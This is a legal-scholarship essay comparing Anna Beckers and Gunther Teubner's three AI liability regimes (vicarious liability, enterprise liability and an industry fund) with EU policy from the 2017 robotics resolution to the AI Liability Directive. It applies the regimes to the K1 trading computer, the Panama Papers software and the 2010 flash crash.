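# Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner's three liability regimes and EU policy on AI liability, 2017 to 2026

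## The three liability regimes and the gap they are meant to fill

Most liability rules, which determine who has to pay for harm, presuppose a person who did something wrong, and they fit badly where software makes decisions that nobody specified in advance. Anna Beckers, professor of private law and social theory at Maastricht University, and Gunther Teubner, emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt, have proposed three liability regimes for such cases, one for each way they think AI systems cause harm. They worked on the proposal while the European Union was trying to solve the same problem. An expert group advised the European Commission in 2019, the European Parliament passed a resolution in 2020, and the Commission proposed two directives in 2022. The Commission withdrew one of them in 2025, and the other became law.

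Before collaborating with Beckers, Teubner distinguished three risks in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2018): software that decides on its own, people and software working closely together, and computers tightly linked to other computers. Beckers and Teubner's *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes a liability regime for each. Hart Publishing's edition is dated January 2022, though Beckers and Teubner cite the book as a work of 2021. Their article *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023), in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, condenses the model into numbered rules. They describe the German edition, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), as a heavily revised and updated translation. Its worked cases include ChatGPT.

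### The responsibility gap

Under fault liability, the ordinary kind, a person pays if they breached a duty of care and the breach caused the harm. Under strict liability, someone who runs a dangerous but permitted activity, such as a railway or a nuclear plant, pays for harm resulting from that danger even if they breached no duty of care. In Germany, only the legislature can make an activity subject to strict liability, and compensation normally covers bodily injury and property damage but not pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from either. Product liability falls on the manufacturer of a defective product. Under vicarious liability, a principal pays for the wrongful act of a helper, as when a firm is liable for an employee who mishandles a customer's order.

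An AI system can cause harm even though its programmer, its manufacturer and the business running it all met their duties. In that case nobody is liable for fault, and strict liability doesn't apply unless the system is driving a car. Vicarious liability fails because, on the prevailing view, a helper needs legal capacity, and software has none. Beckers and Teubner argue that product liability also gives the victim nothing once the manufacturer shows that it met all its duties. The victim therefore bears the loss, and they call this a responsibility gap.

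The liability gap is clearest in contract law. A care home that sends a nurse is liable for the nurse's mistakes under section 278 of the German Civil Code. If it sends a care robot and can prove that it chose, maintained and supervised the robot properly, it is not liable. In the German edition, Beckers and Teubner list eight such situations, including high-frequency trading, forecasts from big data and contracts that software concludes by itself. Some of their examples are weaker, such as the lawyer who filed a brief citing a judgment that a chatbot had invented. A lawyer who files citations without checking them has presumably breached a duty, and the gap exists only where everyone was careful.

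Marietta Auer, a German legal scholar, does not think such a gap is a defect. According to Beckers and Teubner's German edition, she holds that victims must bear these losses as an ordinary risk of life. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, a short reply to Teubner's earlier work, Auer (2019) argued that damages are the exception in private law. Most harm probably comes about by what lawyers call accident, and the victim bears it without anyone finding this scandalous. The mere fact that software was involved does not settle who should pay.

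Beckers and Teubner call that reply almost cynical. They argue that the risk is new and that the people who profit from it created it. If those people never pay for harm from their systems' unforeseeable behaviour, the law in effect subsidises the most dangerous part of what the systems do, and society gets too much of it. They also argue from equal treatment that a business should not escape liability by giving software the job it used to give an employee.

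Auer had rejected the comparison with employees because software cannot fear a claim from its principal. The threat of a claim therefore cannot influence its behavior, and holding the principal liable for its breach loses its purpose. This is right about the software, but Beckers and Teubner's incentive argument concerns the operator, who chooses whether to use the software and how widely. They still disagree with Auer about how far duties of care can stretch. Auer expects stricter, more objective duties and shifts in the burden of proof to be enough, with no new legal status for software. Beckers and Teubner answer that even overstretched duties leave cases in which everybody met them. Neither side estimates how many such cases there would be, though the number matters a good deal to their disagreement.

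### From machine behaviour to liability rules

The typology comes from computer science. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues distinguished in *Nature* between individual machine behaviour, collective behaviour among machines, and hybrid behaviour of humans and machines together. Beckers and Teubner call it a technology-determinist short circuit to derive liability directly from these categories. They place "socio-digital institutions" between behaviour and liability, meaning settled expectations about how algorithms behave in a given social setting. A program's code does not determine whether it is a mere tool or somebody's agent, since the same program can be a tool in one setting and an agent in another.

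| Machine behaviour | Institution | Risk | Regime | Who pays | Status of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ("actant") | Digital assistance | Autonomous decisions after delegation | Vicarious liability | The user or operator | Partial legal capacity |
| Hybrid | Human-machine association | Collective decisions nobody can trace to one member | Enterprise liability | Members of the network, usually the producer first | Node in a network |
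| Collective ("crowd", later "swarm") | Interconnectivity | Exposure to opaque, linked algorithms | Fund | The industry | Part of a risk pool |

Which regime applies depends mostly on the source of the risk. An actant is a single algorithm that makes a decision on a task someone delegated to it, and the risk comes from delegating the task. In a hybrid, a human and an algorithm act together, and the risk comes from their cooperation. In a crowd, linked systems operate without a human partner, and the risk comes from people's exposure to what those systems do.

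The social theory behind the three regimes is not fully consistent. Ochs (2025), a sociologist at Kassel, points out in *Anna Beckers / Gunther Teubner, Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, a largely admiring review, that for crowds Beckers and Teubner rely on systems theory, which treats technology and society as separate worlds. For hybrids they rely on actor-network theory, a central premise of which is that no such separation exists. Ochs still finds the resulting liability framework coherent, and the mismatch is probably not a problem for lawyers, who can ask whether a wrong decision traces back to one algorithm, to a mixed group or to no one in particular without holding either theory.

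### K1 and vicarious liability

Samathur Li, a Hong Kong tycoon, sued an investment broker named Costa for $23 million over the failures of a computer called K1. K1 searched online sources to gauge investors' mood and used it to predict US stock futures. Its simulated results were very promising, but it regularly lost money in live trading. On 14 February 2018, a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level, cost Li over $20 million. According to Beckers and Teubner, Li's lawsuit was the first known case of its kind to reach the courts.

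If Li can prove that Costa personally breached a broker's duties, ordinary fault liability is enough. If not, the claim depends on five conditions:

1. A person or organisation delegated a task to an algorithm. This holds if Costa's contract with Li covered managing the portfolio and Costa left that job to K1.
2. The task required autonomous decisions. Reading investors' mood and trading on it plainly does.
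3. The algorithm acted wrongfully in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain. The authors present K1 as a black box, so they take this as given.
4. The act amounts to a breach of a contractual or tortious duty of care. Here the authors are quick. They call the stop-loss order an unlawful decision and move on, but a losing trade is not in itself a breach, and Li would have to show which standard of portfolio management K1 failed to meet.
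5. The act caused the damage. Li would have to link the loss to the order, and on the facts as told the link looks direct.

If all five conditions hold, Costa alone pays as principal. Compensation follows the usual rules of contract and tort, so it includes pure economic loss, the only kind Li suffered. Other writers would also treat the manufacturer, or the "backend operator" who supplies updates and services in the background, as a principal. Beckers and Teubner reject this because the user took on the specific risk of delegating. They say that product liability stays available for faults in programming, manufacture and monitoring, so the user's exclusive liability seems to cover only the delegation risk.

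For this to work, K1 must be able to perform and breach Costa's contractual duties. The authors mean only this by partial legal capacity here, but where software concludes contracts, the term would also cover acting as an agent whose declarations bind the principal. K1 would not pay damages itself. The authors argue that courts could grant this status without waiting for a statute, as they have done for certain associations of people. Full legal personhood would go too far for now, since today's software serves other people's interests and has no business of its own.

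### The Panama Papers and enterprise liability

An international consortium of journalists used software to mark, sort and select documents in the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore finance. Beckers and Teubner add an invented harm to this real case. They suppose that the investigation accuses a person or company that had nothing to do with the misconduct, even though the software ran as programmed and the journalists checked its output diligently.

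Enterprise liability applies if vicarious liability does not. The claimant must show that humans and machines cooperated and that their cooperation led to an unlawful decision. Their activities must be so closely intertwined that nobody can attribute the decision to the human or to the algorithm, or link any single contribution to the damage. The claimant must still prove that the collective decision caused the harm. In *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations*, Beckers and Teubner defend the underlying idea that such a group can count as an actor even where no member is individually accountable.

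The wrongful act is first attributed to the hybrid as a whole, so the claimant doesn't have to establish who did what. Because the hybrid has no assets, the members of the network behind it then pay the damages: producers, programmers, traders and the humans inside the hybrid. Journalists can therefore have to pay part of the damages even if they were careful. In the Panama case, the victim could sue the central node of the network, either the controlling news organisation or the producer of the software.

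Beckers and Teubner give different answers about whom the injured party should claim against first. Their numbered rules direct the claim primarily at the producer, as the hub. In the body of the same article, each member of the network is liable for its share, and a single first payer is an exception for networks that one company coordinates by contract. In the later German edition, as Ochs describes it, the injured party can turn to any member as a "one-stop shop", and that member then recovers the rest from the others.

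Each network member's share of liability depends on its economic benefit and its control. As a hypothetical example of recourse, suppose the damage is €900,000 and the software producer pays all of it. The producer drew 30% of the benefit and held 50% of the control, the news organisation 60% and 40%, and a trader who sold the software 10% of each. If both criteria count equally, the shares are 40%, 50% and 10%. The producer collects €450,000 from the news organisation and €90,000 from the trader, and bears the remaining €360,000. If control counts double, the producer bears €390,000 and the news organisation €420,000. In the Yale article the authors name both criteria but give no weights, so members of a real network could litigate over how to weigh them.

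The algorithm has the legal status of a network node here. For the longer term, Beckers and Teubner recommend in the German edition that the hybrid itself be recognised as a full legal person. They offer network liability as what lawyers can do under existing law.

### The flash crash and the fund

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones plunged and investors lost billions, while Wall Street's trading algorithms behaved in ways nobody could understand. US prosecutors singled out one trader, Navinder Sarao, for spoofing, or placing false orders to lure other traders' algorithms into following. Beckers and Teubner accept that spoofing triggered the crash, but they attribute most of the damage to many similarly programmed algorithms reinforcing one another faster than any human could intervene.

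A fund pays if neither of the other regimes applies, interconnected algorithmic decisions together caused the damage, and those decisions breach a contractual or tortious duty. A regulatory agency runs it. Firms in the industry contribute in advance according to market share, and after a disaster the agency can call on those best placed to solve the problem. For the flash crash, this means a fairly small market access fee on the users and producers of trading algorithms, supervised by the financial authorities. The authorities could also order a "digital clean-up", for instance by making firms slow their algorithms down. The idea comes from the US Superfund for environmental damage, which combines compensation with rules on clean-up and prevention.

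The fund would not compensate investors for losses from ordinary volatility. They would have to show that the networked algorithms broke market regulations or rules of conduct. The limit is sensible but awkward, since Beckers and Teubner introduce the case as one in which each algorithm acts correctly on its own. Someone would have to identify a rule that the algorithms broke collectively even though none broke any rule individually.

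### Why three

Beckers and Teubner's model places K1 and the flash crash under different regimes, because Costa delegated a task to K1, while nobody delegated anything to the crowd in the flash crash. Liability rules organised by industry would treat both cases as finance and leave the Panama Papers to media law.

Andrea Bertolini defends sorting liability rules by industry or device. He would, for instance, keep drones and driverless cars apart because their technology, surroundings and likely accidents differ. Beckers and Teubner expect this approach to produce countless special rules that always come late. Their example is ChatGPT, which reached the market while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, with a definition of "AI system" that in their view did not properly fit generative models. They worry even more that legislators will write rules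 for whichever technology is in the news, so that victims of self-driving cars get strong protection while hospital patients harmed by an algorithm get none. They think this violates equal treatment and technology neutrality, the principle that functionally equivalent technologies should carry equal burdens. They allow exceptions, but whoever wants one has to argue for it.

A single rule for all AI fails for a different reason. Strict liability would make the operator bear all the liability, even where programmers, producers or a whole industry created the risk. Making each algorithm a legal person would not help someone harmed by a crowd of algorithms, who would still have to find the responsible one among thousands. Beckers and Teubner concede that one broad rule would adapt more easily to new technology, but they think its vague terms would reduce legal certainty too much. Their own model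 has some of the same problem, because "so densely intertwined" is also a vague term.

Some cases are hard to assign to a regime. García-Micó's favourable 2023 review, *Anna Beckers & Gunther Teubner, Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, gives Google Autocomplete, which completes search queries as the user types, as an example of interconnected algorithms, but Beckers and Teubner treat it as digital assistance. The classification determines who pays. Under vicarious liability it is the principal, presumably Google as the operator, and under the third regime it is an industry fund. The flash crash is also hard to classify. Beckers and Teubner say in a footnote that a case belongs to one of the first two regimes once legal analysis identifies human involvement, and Sarao was certainly involved. They would answer that he only set off the crash from outside, but then the result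 depends on how far back one traces the causes.

In the Yale article, they deal with such overlaps by ranking the regimes. Vicarious liability comes first, enterprise liability applies only if the conditions for vicarious liability are not met, and the fund pays only if neither of the others applies. They have not always put it that way. The Hart book has a section headed "No Priority for a Liability Regime", and the corresponding heading in the German edition is "Priority rules?". The ranking helps a court that thinks two regimes fit, but it does not help the court determine whether a decision can be traced to a single algorithm, and the claimant has to resolve that question before the ranking is of any use.

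## 2017 to 2020: the Expert Group report and the Parliament's resolutions

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's resolution on robotics of 16 February 2017 asked the Commission to propose liability rules for robots and to consider creating a legal status for them. At least the most advanced autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", with duties that included making good any damage they caused. The victim could then sue the robot if nobody behind it had done anything wrong.

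A robot owns nothing, so someone has to fund it. Beckers and Teubner quote a scheme by the legal scholar Susanne Beck in which a public register would list every such robot, much as a commercial register lists companies. Manufacturers and users would have to provide the robot with capital before anyone used it in public, and the amount would depend on its dangers and degree of autonomy, among other things.

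The idea of giving AI systems legal personality met much resistance, including an open letter to the Commission in 2018. Some objections were ethical, but the practical one was harder to answer. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies imagined a fully autonomous car that is itself liable for accidents. If the car's assets are too small, victims will seek compensation from the person who benefits from the car. If the assets can cover what existing law would pay, making the car a legal person is a formality. The Parliament gave up the idea and in October 2020 called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary. The German Jurists' Conference unanimously rejected electronic persons in 2022.

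Beckers and Teubner also reject electronic persons, for now. Money set aside for each one would be dead capital, and makers and users would escape liability if only the machine were liable. They would reconsider once programs stop serving other people's interests and act as "digital entrepreneurs", with their own resources and profit to pursue. Studies they cite found only two extreme cases of organisations run by algorithms, Plantoid and Metronome, and even these needed some human action. That evidence dates from 2021, but more capable software would not by itself meet their test, which depends on whose interests the software serves.

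### The Expert Group's findings

The Commission set up the Expert Group in March 2018 and limited its mandate to liability outside contract. A case like K1, in which the investor had a contract with the broker, was therefore borderline. The group reached 34 key findings, including some on producers that anticipated the later reform of product liability.

Beckers and Teubner do not discuss the report in their Yale article, and the comparison that follows is not theirs. The Expert Group does not cite Teubner in the report's first 108 footnotes, which run up to the findings on vicarious liability, although his *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* had appeared the year before. On legal personality, it cites Lawrence Solum, Ugo Pagallo and Gerhard Wagner, among others.

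Like the Expert Group, Beckers and Teubner reject a single rule for all AI. In finding 4, the Expert Group calls it impossible to find one solution for the whole spectrum of risks. It keeps several kinds of liability side by side, and which of them fits depends on factors such as how dangerous the technology is, who controls it and how hard it is for the victim to prove a claim. Under this approach, a victim may have claims against several people at once. Beckers and Teubner sort cases by how the harmful decision came about, and they rank their regimes, so a victim who can claim against a principal cannot also turn to the fund.

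Finding 8 of the Expert Group's report is that autonomous systems do not need legal personality. The Expert Group argues that the harm they cause can generally be traced to risks attributable to existing people or organisations, and that where it cannot, new rules aimed at individuals are better than a new kind of legal person. In practice, Beckers and Teubner's three regimes also make existing people or organisations pay. The Expert Group's main objection to legal personality is that a system without assets could not pay compensation. This objection does not apply to partial legal capacity, because the system itself would not owe compensation. It does apply to Beckers and Teubner's long-term plan to make the human-machine hybrid a full legal person, which would need its own money.

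Beckers and Teubner differ most from the Expert Group on strict liability, the subject of findings 9 to 12. The Expert Group considers it appropriate for technologies that operate outside private spaces and may typically cause significant harm. For the time being, this mostly means things that move in public, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots above a certain weight and speed. If a robot carrying heavy parts leaves its path, rolls out of the factory and hits a passer-by, the factory should pay without proof of fault. Surgical robots and smart home appliances would usually stay outside the rule, as would K1, because it has no weight or speed. Beckers and Teubner reject strict liability for the decisions of autonomous algorithms because they want liability to depend on a wrongful decision, which the passer-by would then have to prove.

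The two sides also disagree about who should pay. The Expert Group would hold the operator liable, meaning the person who controls the risk and benefits from the technology. A self-driving car may have two operators. Its owner, the frontend operator, decides when and where to travel. The backend operator continuously supplies navigation, map data and software updates, and may control the risk more than the owner does. The legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst developed this distinction and returns to the subject in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Under finding 11, whichever operator has more control is strictly liable. Beckers and Teubner would hold only the user liable for the risk of delegating a task, however much control a company in the background has. The Expert Group made control decisive between two operators because benefit is often very difficult to quantify. That difficulty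 is also a problem for enterprise liability, where each member's share depends on benefit as well as control.

### When a machine replaces a human helper

The Expert Group comes closest to Beckers and Teubner on vicarious liability. It gives the example of a hospital that has met every duty of care but whose surgical robot harms a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. Under finding 18, the hospital should be liable to the same extent as it would be for a human helper. Beckers and Teubner make the same argument from equal treatment.

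The results can still differ, because finding 18 adopts each country's rules on liability for human helpers. Section 831 of the German Civil Code lets a principal avoid liability in tort by showing that it chose and supervised the helper carefully. If a German hospital's cleaning robot injured someone who had no contract with the hospital, the hospital could escape liability by showing that it chose and supervised the robot carefully, and the responsibility gap would reopen. The five conditions in the Beckers and Teubner model do not allow this defence.

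Finding 19 sets the standard for a machine's performance. At first, this is the standard for human helpers. Once machines outperform people, it becomes the performance of comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use. This would supply the missing standard for the stop-loss order in the K1 case. K1 had hardly outperformed human brokers in live trading, so a court could ask whether a competent broker would have placed the same order in the same market.

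Unlike Beckers and Teubner, the Expert Group recommends vicarious liability without partial legal capacity. It cites Roman law, under which masters answered for the wrongs of slaves even though the law treated slaves as property. Wendehorst explains how the same result is possible today, using the example of someone who uses AI to assess a customer's creditworthiness. That person already owes a proper assessment. If the software miscalculates, the court can compare the software's output with what the user owed, without deciding whether the software could owe anything itself.

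A legislature could therefore enact finding 18 without giving software any legal status. Courts face more difficulty where the prevailing doctrine requires a helper to have legal capacity. Recognising software's partial capacity would satisfy that requirement, but courts could also extend the rules on human helpers by analogy, an option the Expert Group mentions. Partial capacity is more useful when software concludes contracts that bind its principal, a subject outside the group's mandate. Beckers and Teubner want software to have a consistent status across contract and tort. That is a respectable reason to recognise partial capacity, but finding 18 does not require it.

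### Joint liability and compensation funds

Finding 29 solves a problem of proof, though it resembles enterprise liability. It applies when several parties cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to provide parts of a "commercial and technological unit". The victim must show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but need not show which. Each provider is then liable for the whole sum. Under finding 30, whether the parts form a unit depends on joint marketing, technical interdependence and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

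Wendehorst mentions a smart watering system that floods the premises. The cause could be the system itself, a humidity sensor or the weather data. If three firms marketed these parts together and one of the parts was defective, the owner could sue any of the firms. If the owner had bought the sensor separately, the case for treating the parts as a unit would be weaker. If no part gave rise to liability, finding 29 would not help the owner.

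The person wrongly accused in the Panama Papers case would have this problem, since neither the software nor any journalist individually did anything wrong. Under enterprise liability, the network pays anyway because the group's decision was unlawful. Beckers and Teubner's proposal also allows the humans inside the hybrid to be held liable, whereas finding 29 covers only those who provide part of the unit.

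The funds differ just as much. Under finding 34, a fund may pay victims who are entitled to compensation but cannot collect it, for example because an uninsured drone operator has gone bankrupt. Beckers and Teubner's proposed fund pays where interconnected algorithms together breached a duty and nobody can identify a liable person. The drone victim could be paid by the Expert Group's fund but not by Beckers and Teubner's, because a liable operator exists. An investor who lost money in a flash crash would get nothing from the Expert Group's fund without a valid claim against someone. A country could therefore set up both funds with little overlap.

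### Bertolini's case for narrower rules

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the Expert Group contradicted itself by rejecting one-size-fits-all solutions but then discussing smart homes, robots and financial software as one category, divided only into high and low risk. They find this distinction too vague to apply. The Expert Group mentioned a minimum weight and speed but gave no figures. Bertolini and Episcopo also criticise it for favouring rules of evidence over substantive rules and for ruling out electronic personhood entirely.

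They argue for separate rules for each class of applications, pointing out that existing law already treats medical malpractice, traffic accidents, nuclear accidents and financial intermediaries separately. They see no reason to put a doctor and a financial intermediary under the same rules just because both use AI. They also doubt that victims would use a general rule much. Under the general product liability directive, claims over technologically advanced products are less frequent because the damages are often small compared with the cost of suing.

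Bertolini had already defended this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a 2020 study for the European Parliament. Beckers and Teubner cite the study as an example of two opposite mistakes. One footnote in the Yale article lists it among works that favour uniform strict liability, and another cites it as the source for "ad hoc regulations". The two descriptions are compatible if strict liability applies to every class and only the person who pays varies, but Beckers and Teubner do not say so. They object both to the number of rules and to the influence that each industry's lobbying power would have on its regime.

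Part of the criticism of the Expert Group does not apply to the three regimes. Bertolini and Episcopo point out that not all advanced technology is autonomous, and give the example of a robotic prosthesis that follows its wearer's commands. Vicarious liability would not apply to the prosthesis, since nobody has delegated a decision to it. Their point about differences between sectors has more force, because K1 and a care robot fall under the same regime. Beckers and Teubner take account of the sector when they ask whether the software breached a duty, as a broker's duties differ from a care home's. But the user pays in both cases, whereas Bertolini wants to decide for each class of application who should pay, whether to cap the damages and whether insurance is feasible.

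### The October 2020 resolution

The Parliament preferred a general rule. On 20 October 2020, it asked the Commission for a regulation on AI liability and attached a complete draft. According to Wendehorst, the draft would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, with *force majeure* as their only defence, and required them to carry insurance. An annex was to list all high-risk systems, but the Parliament left it blank after the list in an April 2020 version met heavy resistance because of its inconsistencies. The Commission later proposed fault-based rules instead of the Parliament's strict liability regime.

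Under the resolution, both frontend and backend operators could be strictly liable, but the backend operator only where the Product Liability Directive did not already apply. The Expert Group had wanted to hold liable only the operator with more control. In the Yale article, Beckers and Teubner reject the view that a backend operator can be a principal, and cite the resolution as an example of that view.

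For all other AI systems, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this by showing either that the system had started without the operator's knowledge despite reasonable precautions, or that the operator had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates. Wendehorst objects that consumers would bear the same burden for a smart lawnmower or kitchen stove. By Beckers and Teubner's reasoning, the rule is too lenient, because an operator who rebuts the presumption owes the victim nothing and the responsibility gap remains.

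The draft capped strict liability at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage and for "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss. The Parliament opposed a publicly financed EU fund to fill gaps in insurance, but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as mass damage far above the caps, or harm from a system that was not yet on the high-risk list and therefore not insured. These funds would mostly supplement the operator's liability, whereas a fund for flash crashes would have to work without a liable operator.

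### Too far and not far enough

Beckers and Teubner criticise the Parliament's proposal for operator liability, among others. They argue that strict liability goes too far, because the operator pays even when the software acted lawfully, and not far enough, because it normally covers only bodily injury and property damage. They attribute both problems to treating software as a dangerous object. Strict liability was made for objects that malfunction, such as locomotives, but the risk with autonomous software is that it makes a wrong decision.

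The Parliament's draft covered some immaterial harm, so the complaint about narrow coverage is only partly justified. But that coverage makes the complaint about lawful conduct more serious. Wendehorst gives the example of recruitment software that advises against a candidate for good reasons and without discriminating. Under strict liability, the operator would have to compensate the candidate for the economic loss, although nobody had done anything wrong. Wendehorst therefore thinks liability for such harm should require some unlawful or otherwise objectionable conduct, to keep it within reasonable limits. Beckers and Teubner take a similar view.

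Wendehorst nevertheless supports strict liability for death, injury and property damage caused by physically dangerous devices, where the objection is weaker. A pedestrian hit by a heavy delivery robot is hurt just as badly if the robot's decision was lawful, and the number of possible claims is limited, unlike the number of claims that disappointed job applicants could bring.

Under the Parliament's draft, Li would probably have recovered little of the K1 loss, leaving aside any claim in contract. Strict liability would apply only if K1 were on the high-risk list and a trading loss counted as immaterial harm. The second condition is doubtful because Li's economic loss did not result from some other harm. If both conditions held, Li could recover at most €1 million (about $1.2 million), roughly 6% of a $20 million loss. If K1 were not on the list, the draft's caps would not apply, but Costa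 could avoid liability by proving that K1 was suitable, monitored and up to date.

Li could recover the whole sum under vicarious liability if the stop-loss order breached a duty. Beckers and Teubner warn that strict liability in a case like this would "open the floodgates to financial liability". The caps would have prevented that, but only by limiting every claim to the same maximum, whether the trade was wrongful or unlucky.

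## 2022 to 2025: the AI Liability Directive, from proposal to withdrawal

On 28 September 2022 the Commission answered the Parliament's call for strict liability with two draft directives. One revised the rules on defective products. The other, the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as the AI Liability Directive (AILD), kept fault liability but would have made fault-based claims easier to pursue in court. It covered only non-contractual claims. Each member state would have kept its own definition of fault and its own rules on which losses can be compensated, and could have adopted rules more favourable to victims.

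Victims have to prove fault and its causal link to the damage. The Commission worried that when an opaque AI system stands between a person's mistake and the injury, that link may be very expensive or even impossible to prove. This worry was largely a forecast. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), most of the systems in question had not yet reached the market, and the difficulty had not arisen in any court case.

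### Disclosure and presumed fault

The AI Act requires companies that supply or professionally use high-risk AI systems to keep records, but it gives injured people no right to see them. Article 3 of the AILD would have let courts order disclosure, even before the victim had sued anyone. The victim would first have had to ask the provider or user for the evidence and be refused, and then give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. The court could have ordered only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have had to take trade secrets into account.

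If a defendant in a damages case disobeyed such an order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant rebutted the presumption. Refusing the victim's own request, before any court was involved, would not trigger the presumption.

Article 3 helped only people harmed by high-risk systems, and even they needed some evidence before they could obtain more. Cristina Frattone warns in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the plausibility test could have overwhelmed claimants and made the right to disclosure less useful.

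### The presumed causal link

Article 4 divided causation into two steps. The defendant's fault has to influence what the AI system does, which the Commission calls its output, and the output has to cause the damage. A court would have presumed the link between fault and output, but the claimant still had to prove that the output caused the damage. The presumption applied under three conditions:

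1. The claimant proved the defendant's fault, or the court presumed it because the defendant had withheld evidence. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant proved that the output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage.

The Commission gives the example of a provider that neglects to file a required document with an authority and whose system later injures someone. This breach fails the test because the failure to file probably didn't influence the system. Further conditions depended on the system and the defendant.

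| Claim | Fault the claimant had to establish | Further limit on the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Against the provider of a high-risk system | Breach of certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight or accuracy | No presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the link |
| Against the user of a high-risk system | Ignoring the instructions, feeding in irrelevant data, or breaching another duty of care | The same |
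| Over any other AI system | Breach of a protective duty in EU or national law | Only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove |
| Against a private, non-professional user | As above, depending on the system | Only if the user materially interfered with how the system operated, or failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so |

Suppose a cleaning company must confine its robot, which isn't a high-risk system, to the closed half of a station hall, but nobody sets the boundary. The robot drives into the open half and knocks over a passenger. The passenger would have to prove that the company breached its duty and that the robot's movement caused the injury. A court would probably find it reasonably likely that the missing boundary influenced the robot's route, since the Commission uses damage outside a permitted area of operation as an example. If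 proving the exact link were excessively difficult for the passenger, the court would presume it. The company could still escape liability by showing that the robot would have ignored any boundary.

Now suppose the company set the boundary correctly, installed every update and had an employee watching, but the robot crossed the boundary anyway. The passenger cannot prove that the company was at fault, so the presumption does not apply.

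### When everyone has met their duties

The careful cleaning company illustrates the main criticism in the German edition. Beckers and Teubner describe the Commission's approach as an extension of fault liability. The AI Act gives manufacturers and operators duties that vary with the risk of the system, and national courts take account of those duties when they decide whether someone was at fault. Beckers and Teubner grant that this looks elegant, because it uses existing national liability rules and lets the EU reclassify systems as the technology changes. But they object that liability depends only on what people did, not on the system's own part in the harm. If the programmer, manufacturer and operator have all met their statutory duties and the system still causes damage "by itself", the responsibility gap remains.

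This is correct, but it is a criticism of the AI Act and fault liability together, since the AILD itself created no duties of care. The AILD dealt with victims who cannot prove that somebody was careless, not with those harmed even though everyone was careful. Better access to evidence might even hurt the claims of the second group, because the records would show that the defendant did everything right. The AILD could have filled this gap only by accident, if a careful company disobeyed a disclosure order and then had to pay because it could not rebut the presumption of fault.

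The Commission wanted people harmed by AI to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, but it did not promise to compensate every victim. Fault liability gives nothing to someone injured by a conventional machine if everyone was careful, so equal protection doesn't require compensation for a victim of AI in the same situation. Beckers and Teubner instead compare the victim of an algorithm with the victim of an employee, whose employer has to pay. The better comparison depends on what the system does. A robot that vacuums a station hall resembles the machine it replaced, while software that manages a client's portfolio does a broker's job.

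The AILD would have left countries free to adopt Beckers and Teubner's regimes, because it set a minimum and the Commission expressly allowed national rules on liability without fault. None of the proposal's 40 footnotes cites their work. Besides the Expert Group's report, the Commission used three outside studies: a comparison of European tort laws, a behavioural study of consumers and an economic study. All three date from 2021 or earlier, before Hart published its edition of the book.

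### K1, the Panama Papers and the flash crash

The following application of the AILD to the three cases comes neither from Beckers and Teubner nor from the Commission.

The AILD would not have covered Li's most obvious claim over K1, which was for breach of his contract with Costa, because it applied only to non-contractual claims. To sue in tort, he would first need a national law that compensates pure economic loss. K1 would probably not count as high-risk, so he could not use Article 3 to obtain its records. If he could show that Costa had, for instance, put K1 into live trading without the tests a careful broker would run, a court might well presume that this fault led to the stop-loss order, since K1 was a black box. If Costa had tested K1 properly, Li would get nothing, whereas under vicarious liability Costa would still have to pay for a wrongful order.

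The AILD would probably not cover the person wrongly accused in the Panama Papers case. In recital 15 of the preamble, the Commission excludes damage that results from a human assessment when the AI system only supplied information or advice. The journalists' software marked and sorted documents, and the journalists decided what to publish. The Commission reasons that such damage can be traced to a human act. Beckers and Teubner based enterprise liability on the opposite view, that some decisions made by people and software together cannot be traced to either.

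Frattone also criticises recital 15, because people may rely on a system's recommendation without examining it. She suggests that courts could have avoided the exclusion by drawing on the *Schufa* case on credit scoring, in which the EU's Court of Justice dealt with human decisions that rely heavily on an automated score. They could have argued from that ruling that an assessment substantially shaped by a system is no longer purely human. This would have helped some victims of hybrids, but not in the Panama case, where the journalists were not at fault.

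In the flash crash, the AILD might have helped investors against one defendant, Sarao, whose spoofing deliberately breached market rules. If those rules were directly intended to protect investors from such losses, a court could presume that the spoofing led other traders' algorithms to sell. The investors would still have to prove that those sales caused their losses. Even if they succeeded, Sarao could hardly have paid billions. They would have no claim against a firm whose algorithms amplified the crash unless they could find a fault in that firm.

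It is also uncertain whether the trading programs of 2010 would count as the kind of AI that concerned the European Commission. In its impact assessment, the Commission treats programs that follow fixed if-then rules as ordinary software that existing liability law can handle. But simple programs can cause a crash if enough of them react to one another, and a test applied to each program separately could miss that risk.

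### Hacker's alternative

In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker calls the Commission's two drafts half-hearted because they rely mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He wants one EU regulation instead of two badly coordinated directives. He also objects to borrowing the high-risk category from the AI Act, because a risk to society differs from a risk to an individual. K1 illustrates his point, since a program can ruin one investor's portfolio without being listed as a danger to society.

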